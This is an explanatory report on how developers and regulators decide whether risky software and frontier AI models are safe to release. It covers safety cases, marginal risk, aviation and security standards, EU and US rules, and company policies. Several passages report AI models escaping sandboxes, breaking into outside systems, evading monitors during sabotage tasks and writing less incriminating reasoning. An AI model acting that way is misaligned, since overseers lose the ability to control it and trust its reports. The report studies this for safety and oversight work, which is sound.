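Suppose that for $8 million the developer could separate its customers' data so that no single flaw could cost more than $40 million. The expected loss would fall from $20 million to $4 million, even if the developer never found the flaw. That $16 million reduction is twice the cost of the change. The change would save money on average whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 5%, a lower break-even point than the extra month's. It would also reduce the worst outcome from $200 million to $48 million, including the cost of the change.

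Restricted privileges and isolation can protect against attacks that nobody knows about yet. A program with restricted privileges can use only the files and tools it needs for its job, and an isolated one can communicate with few or no other machines. A server that could contact only a short list of approved machines could not have fetched an attacker's code through Log4Shell, even in 2013, when nobody knew about the flaw.

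Monitoring and fast shutdown limit how long an attack lasts. If the $200 million in damage built up evenly over ten days, shutting the system down after one day would limit it to $20 million. Shutdown prevents much less harm when the damage is immediate, as it was with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

These limits can fail too, as Anthropic found when a supposedly isolated test environment turned out to be connected to the internet. If the separation of customers' data had a 10% chance of failing during an attack, the expected loss would be $5.6 million instead of $4 million. That is still far below $20 million, but the developer needs to test the separation as seriously as the product.

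Isolation also can't help when the answer itself is harmful. A model can explain how to make a weapon without access to any files or machines. For that danger, developers have to rely on safeguards, monitoring and control over who can use the model.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

By the time of release, a developer may have a proof about one component, months of fuzzing results, a red team's report and a plan for a staged rollout. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use the method formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

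The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the example system, the main claim might be that a successful attack is unlikely to cost more than $40 million. A proof could support the claim that one customer's account can't read another's data. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so a red team could test the same separation on real hardware, though the team could try only a few of the inputs that the proof covers. Drills could support another claim, that staff would notice an intrusion within a day.

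For AI models, *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four categories: inability (the model is unable to cause the harm), control (outside controls would prevent it), trustworthiness (the model can be trusted not to cause it) and deference (other, trustworthy AI systems have judged the model safe).

Doubt about a single assumption can limit how safe a developer can claim a system is. Suppose tests put the chance of a serious failure at 0.1% if the test attacks resemble real ones, and the developer is 95% sure they do. If it knows nothing about the risk when they don't, it can claim only that the overall chance of failure is below about 5.1%. Further tests that reduced the 0.1% to 0.01% would lower this limit only to about 5.01%. To lower it much further, the developer needs evidence about whether the test attacks resemble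 real ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers the main sources of doubt as well as an overall level of confidence.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for the common case where there is no agreed set of right answers to check a system against. The template compares the new system with the process it would replace. In the worked example, an AI helps a person evaluate bids for a contract. On 200 synthetic cases, the decisions of the AI and a person together were inconsistent 0.2% less often than those of two people. The paper concludes that the new process is no worse than the old one, and slightly better.

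Because the argument is set out in steps, its weak points are easy to see. If each case counts once, 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The argument also assumes that consistent decisions are good ones, but a bidder could consistently fool the AI by hiding instructions for it in the tender. Testing with synthetic tenders would reveal this only if someone had thought to include such an attack.

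Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, argues that safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence. Engineers begin one at the start of development and keep updating it until the system is retired. They already use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

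The reply defends safety cases as safety engineers write them, but it partly concedes Greenblatt's criticism. Feakins and colleagues say that existing safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue from tests of a finished model. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. In one AI template, Feakins and colleagues found no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. AI developers may not be able to copy aerospace fully, though. Engineers know which design choices make a wing strong, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which training choices make a model resist every jailbreak.

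Companies that build products on an AI model need a safety case for the model as part of their own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that the leading developers don't currently provide one. They also warn that an attacker could target the system used to collect the evidence. Someone who can alter the test logs can undermine every claim that depends on them.

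### Who should have to prove what

Because nobody can measure the chance of an unimagined attack, developers have to make many release decisions without proof of either safety or danger. In those cases, a developer can release if its critics have to prove danger, but not if it has to prove safety.

*Taking control* (2023) argues that AI development above a certain level of computing power should be prohibited unless developers provide positive evidence of safety. It objects that company policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse this burden of proof by letting development continue until the danger appears. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a similar objection to the company's *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the document makes OpenAI inclined to release models unless there is incontrovertible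 evidence of immediate danger.

The burden should fall on developers partly because they rarely bear the whole loss. If the developer in the example would pay only $50 million of the $200 million, the extra month would save it $2.5 million on average but cost $8 million. It would skip the month unless the chance of a flaw exceeded 32%, even though the month is worthwhile for society above 8%. The developer also knows the most about the system, so it can produce evidence more cheaply than anyone else.

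The main difficulty is that the required evidence may not exist. *Taking control* acknowledges that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban until they do.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped policy language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptable. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that the change made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

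Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing. The pause shows that the company can still hold back models without the old promise, but outsiders can't rely on a voluntary pause because the company can end it at any time.

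The evidence required for release should probably depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. A company that can withdraw a model within a day could offer it to a small group on modest evidence, provided any harm before withdrawal would be limited. It should need much stronger evidence to publish the model's weights, which it can't take back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead sets the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed ones. Models that exceed them get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while those well below get lighter checks. This saves effort on weak models, but the dividing line rises whenever somebody releases a stronger closed model.

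### Whether risk can rise by small steps

Any standard based on marginal risk can let the total risk build up over successive releases. If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the existing level of risk, 20 models in a row can all pass and together raise the risk to 2.65 times its original level. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can always pass a marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add 10% a month. The post originally suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a hypothetical in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is a single 10% chance, shared by all three,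 that such an AI has been made safe by then. The total risk is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

The author accepted that the original estimate was too simple. The commenter's figures still support the post's main argument, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that it added less than 3 percentage points to a risk of almost 90%.

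Comparisons with competitors are also hard to make accurately. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that a company may not know a rival model's capabilities or safeguards. Even if the comparison is right, weakening safeguards to match a rival's can increase total harm. Accidents such as bad health advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models, and an attacker may be able to do more with two models than with either alone.

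Comparing a new system with an existing one doesn't let safety decline if the existing one is good. Defenders of marginal risk can cite European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. But an AI company that compares its model with a competitor's less protected one may be choosing one of the least safe systems available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) especially criticizes judging open-weight models by marginal risk, because each release permanently raises the level of risk against which developers judge the next.

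One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, a world with only 2023-level technology and one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. A fixed baseline shows how much risk has risen in total, but it can't show what withholding one more model would achieve. Developers could report the risk relative to both baselines.

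Some companies have added their own checks. Anthropic's policy is to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve any risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. OpenAI says that if it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor, it will keep them more protective than the competitor's. This rule prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but allows it to lower its safeguards further if the least careful company does.

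## What laws, standards and company policies require

Release rules differ most in who judges the evidence. An aviation authority can keep an aircraft on the ground until it accepts the software, whereas an AI company in the United States mostly judges its own evidence. None of the main rules requires a developer to show that no unknown flaws remain, but some require measures that limit the damage from such flaws.

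### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions in which it will run. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, usually only up to the second of the seven assurance levels.

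The levels, EAL1 to EAL7, reflect how much evidence the evaluators examine. At EAL4, they read design documents and some source code. EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical description of the design, but it does not require a proof about the code, such as the one for seL4.

The laboratory also searches for vulnerabilities, and at higher levels it has to consider stronger attackers. For EAL2, the product must be "resistant to attacks performed by an attacker possessing Basic attack potential". Evaluators score each attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack scores 10 if it takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points) with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, which add no points. A product vulnerable to this attack could still get an EAL2 certificate, which covers scores up to 9, but not an EAL4 certificate,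 which covers scores up to 13.

A certificate is therefore a claim about a specified attacker, and a search for flaws can support a claim of that kind. But an attack's difficulty score can change even if the product does not. If an AI model lets a competent non-specialist (3 points) carry out the same attack in a day (0 points), the score falls from 10 to 3, and the product no longer meets the EAL2 requirement.

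Products can also be certified despite serious flaws that an ordinary attacker could exploit. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. Each certificate covers one version in one configuration, so a customer who installs a security patch is, strictly speaking, running an uncertified product. Developers can add a commitment to repair flaws, as Microsoft did for Windows 2000, but none of the seven levels requires one.

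### DO-178C

American and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for aircraft software. The developer assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic failures and has 71 objectives, while Level D has 26 and Level E has none. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the author has to check the work.

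The objectives cover planning, requirements, code and tests. For example, developers must trace every piece of Level A code to a requirement and test each decision in it thoroughly. If a decision combines ten yes-or-no conditions, testing every combination takes 1,024 tests. The standard instead requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which can take as few as 11. Those tests are good at exposing a condition that has no effect, but they leave up to 1,013 combinations untested.

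None of the standard's objectives is a failure rate. The usual target for catastrophic failures is one in 10^9 hours, which Butler and Finelli calculated is far too rare for tests to confirm. The standard states that methods for predicting software reliability did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". It therefore prescribes a careful process intended to leave few mistakes. That is a sensible response, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail. The standard also cautions against treating a software level as a failure rate.

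The process mainly checks software against its requirements, so it can miss a dangerous requirement. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS was doing what its requirements specified. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The aviation authority judges the evidence, but it delegates many checks, often to the manufacturer's employees. After release, manufacturers must report dangerous failures, and the authority can order repairs or ground the fleet. DO-178C covers mistakes, while separate standards, including DO-326A, cover deliberate interference.

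### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the European Union. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027.

From then on, manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This rule would not have kept products with Log4Shell off the market before Chen reported the vulnerability, and neither would the similar guarantee that Apache's logging team is working towards.

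Other requirements help against unknown flaws. Manufacturers must limit their products' attack surface, reduce the impact of incidents and test security regularly. They must also provide free security updates, generally for at least five years.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products, though makers of firewalls and some other important products need an outside assessment. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements.

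A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. A private report like Chen's would not trigger these deadlines, because nobody yet had evidence of an attack. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that early reports would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws, which an intruder could steal or an agency could use for spying. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report in some cases, but this doesn't remove the risk.

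### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria. The code came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined.

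Signatories may release a model only if its systemic (large-scale) risks are "determined to be acceptable". The developer itself sets the criteria and decides whether the risks meet them, then sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can question the report, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

The code deals with unknown risks more directly than most of the other rules. Developers must look for risks beyond the four it names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards, and they normally need independent evaluators. After release, they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But developers have no objective way to set a safety margin for unknown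 attacks, so two developers with the same evidence could choose very different margins.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for safeguards.

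Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and any imminent danger of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

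The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a developer might argue that its framework didn't have to cover an attack nobody had imagined.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's published framework under both SB 53 and the EU code. It uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's older release policy defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the framework's threshold but not the older policy's definition.

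### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026), it told the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to work through bodies including the National Security Agency to set up tests for advanced models and a voluntary framework for developers. The order prohibits requiring a licence or clearance before release, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes.

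Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days before release, but accounts of the order differ on which release that means. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes it as the broader release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describe it as the release to other trusted partners. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the signed order with an earlier draft, so its more specific reading is probably right. If so, the public might wait longer than 30 days, because partners would use the model first.

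The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to measure many abilities, but it is a short time for finding a new kind of attack. Five people working full time for a month put in about 900 hours. If they found no universal jailbreak, the zero-failure bound would show only that similar testers need at least 300 hours on average to find one.

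*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, so they don't seem to be mainly about jailbreaks. A high score would show that a model needs strong safeguards, but not whether its developer has built them.

The government finished its framework for testing AI models by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests were any good, or know what score would make the government object to a release.

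The government's strongest intervention so far was the June directive that took Fable 5 offline. It relied on export-control law instead of the voluntary scheme, and came ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, so developers may reasonably doubt how voluntary the scheme is.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls on their models, outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and continues to oppose federal legislation.

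Courts may therefore judge some of this evidence after an incident. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

### What permits a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. The company can release a model that reaches High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

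OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may find ways to get more out of the model. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It must also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Staff can check for those conditions after release, but the documents don't specify how much evidence is enough.

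In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. Its policy had required it to halt development at that rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced the Critical rating and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

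In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to stop attacks that got past the model. Other tests gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. *Path to Astra* does not state how many of these tests OpenAI ran or what refusal rate Astra needed to reach.

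Other evidence was less favourable. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra tried to attack outside projects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both sets of results can be right, because the scenarios differed. But a policy that requires risks to be "sufficiently" minimized gives little guidance on how much weight to give each set.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in which monitors raised about half as many serious flags. Part of that drop could in principle come from monitors missing misbehaviour.

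### OpenAI's November account

By August, OpenAI had called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing policy, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues, and described full safety cases as a goal.

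OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

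OpenAI assumes that any single safeguard may fail, so it trains its models to behave well, isolates them, blocks dangerous actions and monitors them. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. Before releasing its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

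In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported a rule that a process would stop at once if staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On 20 September, during a training task, an agent used a flaw in the environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

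OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the September incident suggests that deciding to give the order can take far longer. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent layers. The monitoring worked against a flaw nobody had listed in advance, which is better evidence for the layered approach than a test of known attacks would be.

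OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These outside groups can supply independent evidence, but under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

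Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards for its most capable models to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, but the company still had to decide how much persistence they should withstand. The 2026 policy relies more on a written judgement about whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Safeguards lower the risks, but a model with weaker safeguards could also pass if its benefits were large enough.

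The company's decisions in November 2026 were stricter than that policy seems to require. Amodei announced on 30 November that, besides pausing general releases, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. General releases will stay paused until Anthropic decides that its filters against misuse have improved enough.

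The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists dangerous abilities, called critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case before making the model generally available. An internal governance body must find that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. The company can revise the safety case after release if red teaming or a new threat shows it is out of date.

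OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore ask whether the remaining risk is low enough, while Anthropic also asks what the release would achieve. None of the three policies sets a number of hours, a jailbreak cost or a success rate that would be enough to decide this. Outsiders could check a fixed number more easily, but like the Common Criteria scores, it could soon become too lenient as attackers improve.

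### Scores for company frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, published a comparison of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

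| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on listed dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

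The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company that searches hard for unknown risks without promising to could score poorly, and one that neglects its promises could score well. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria build on an earlier proposal that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, helped to write. A different group might have chosen other criteria or weights. But weighting can't easily explain the near-zero scores on unknown risks, because they concern a single question.

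The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and the governance framework OpenAI published in May. OpenAI might get some credit for its written justifications, but its phrase "acceptable levels" would probably draw the same criticism as before.

### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Evidence required | Judge | Duty after release | Treatment of unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
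| Common Criteria | Documents and tests that support a security target | Licensed laboratory and national body | None, unless the developer adds one | Resistance to an attacker of a stated strength |
| DO-178C | Up to 71 objectives, mostly about process | Aviation authority and its delegates | Aviation law requires reports of dangerous failures | Left to separate security standards |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment and no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes an outside body | Free updates, and a warning within 24 hours of learning of active exploitation | Smaller attack surface and limits on damage |
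| EU Code of Practice | Report explaining why systemic risks are acceptable | Developer, with review by the AI Office | Monitoring, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Search for unlisted risks, safety margins and outside evaluators |
| SB 53 | Published framework and a report on each new model | Developer, with enforcement by the state | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | Covers "foreseeable" risks |
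| US order and framework | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | Federal agencies | None made public | Not made public |
| OpenAI's policies | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Company leaders, with board oversight | Monitoring, investigation and incident reports | Several layers of safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy | Report on whether benefits justify risks | Company, with board and trust approval in some cases | Regular risk reports | Judgement in each risk report |
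| Google DeepMind's policy | Safety case for each dangerous ability reached | Internal governance body | Revision of the safety case when needed | Red teaming and updated threat models |
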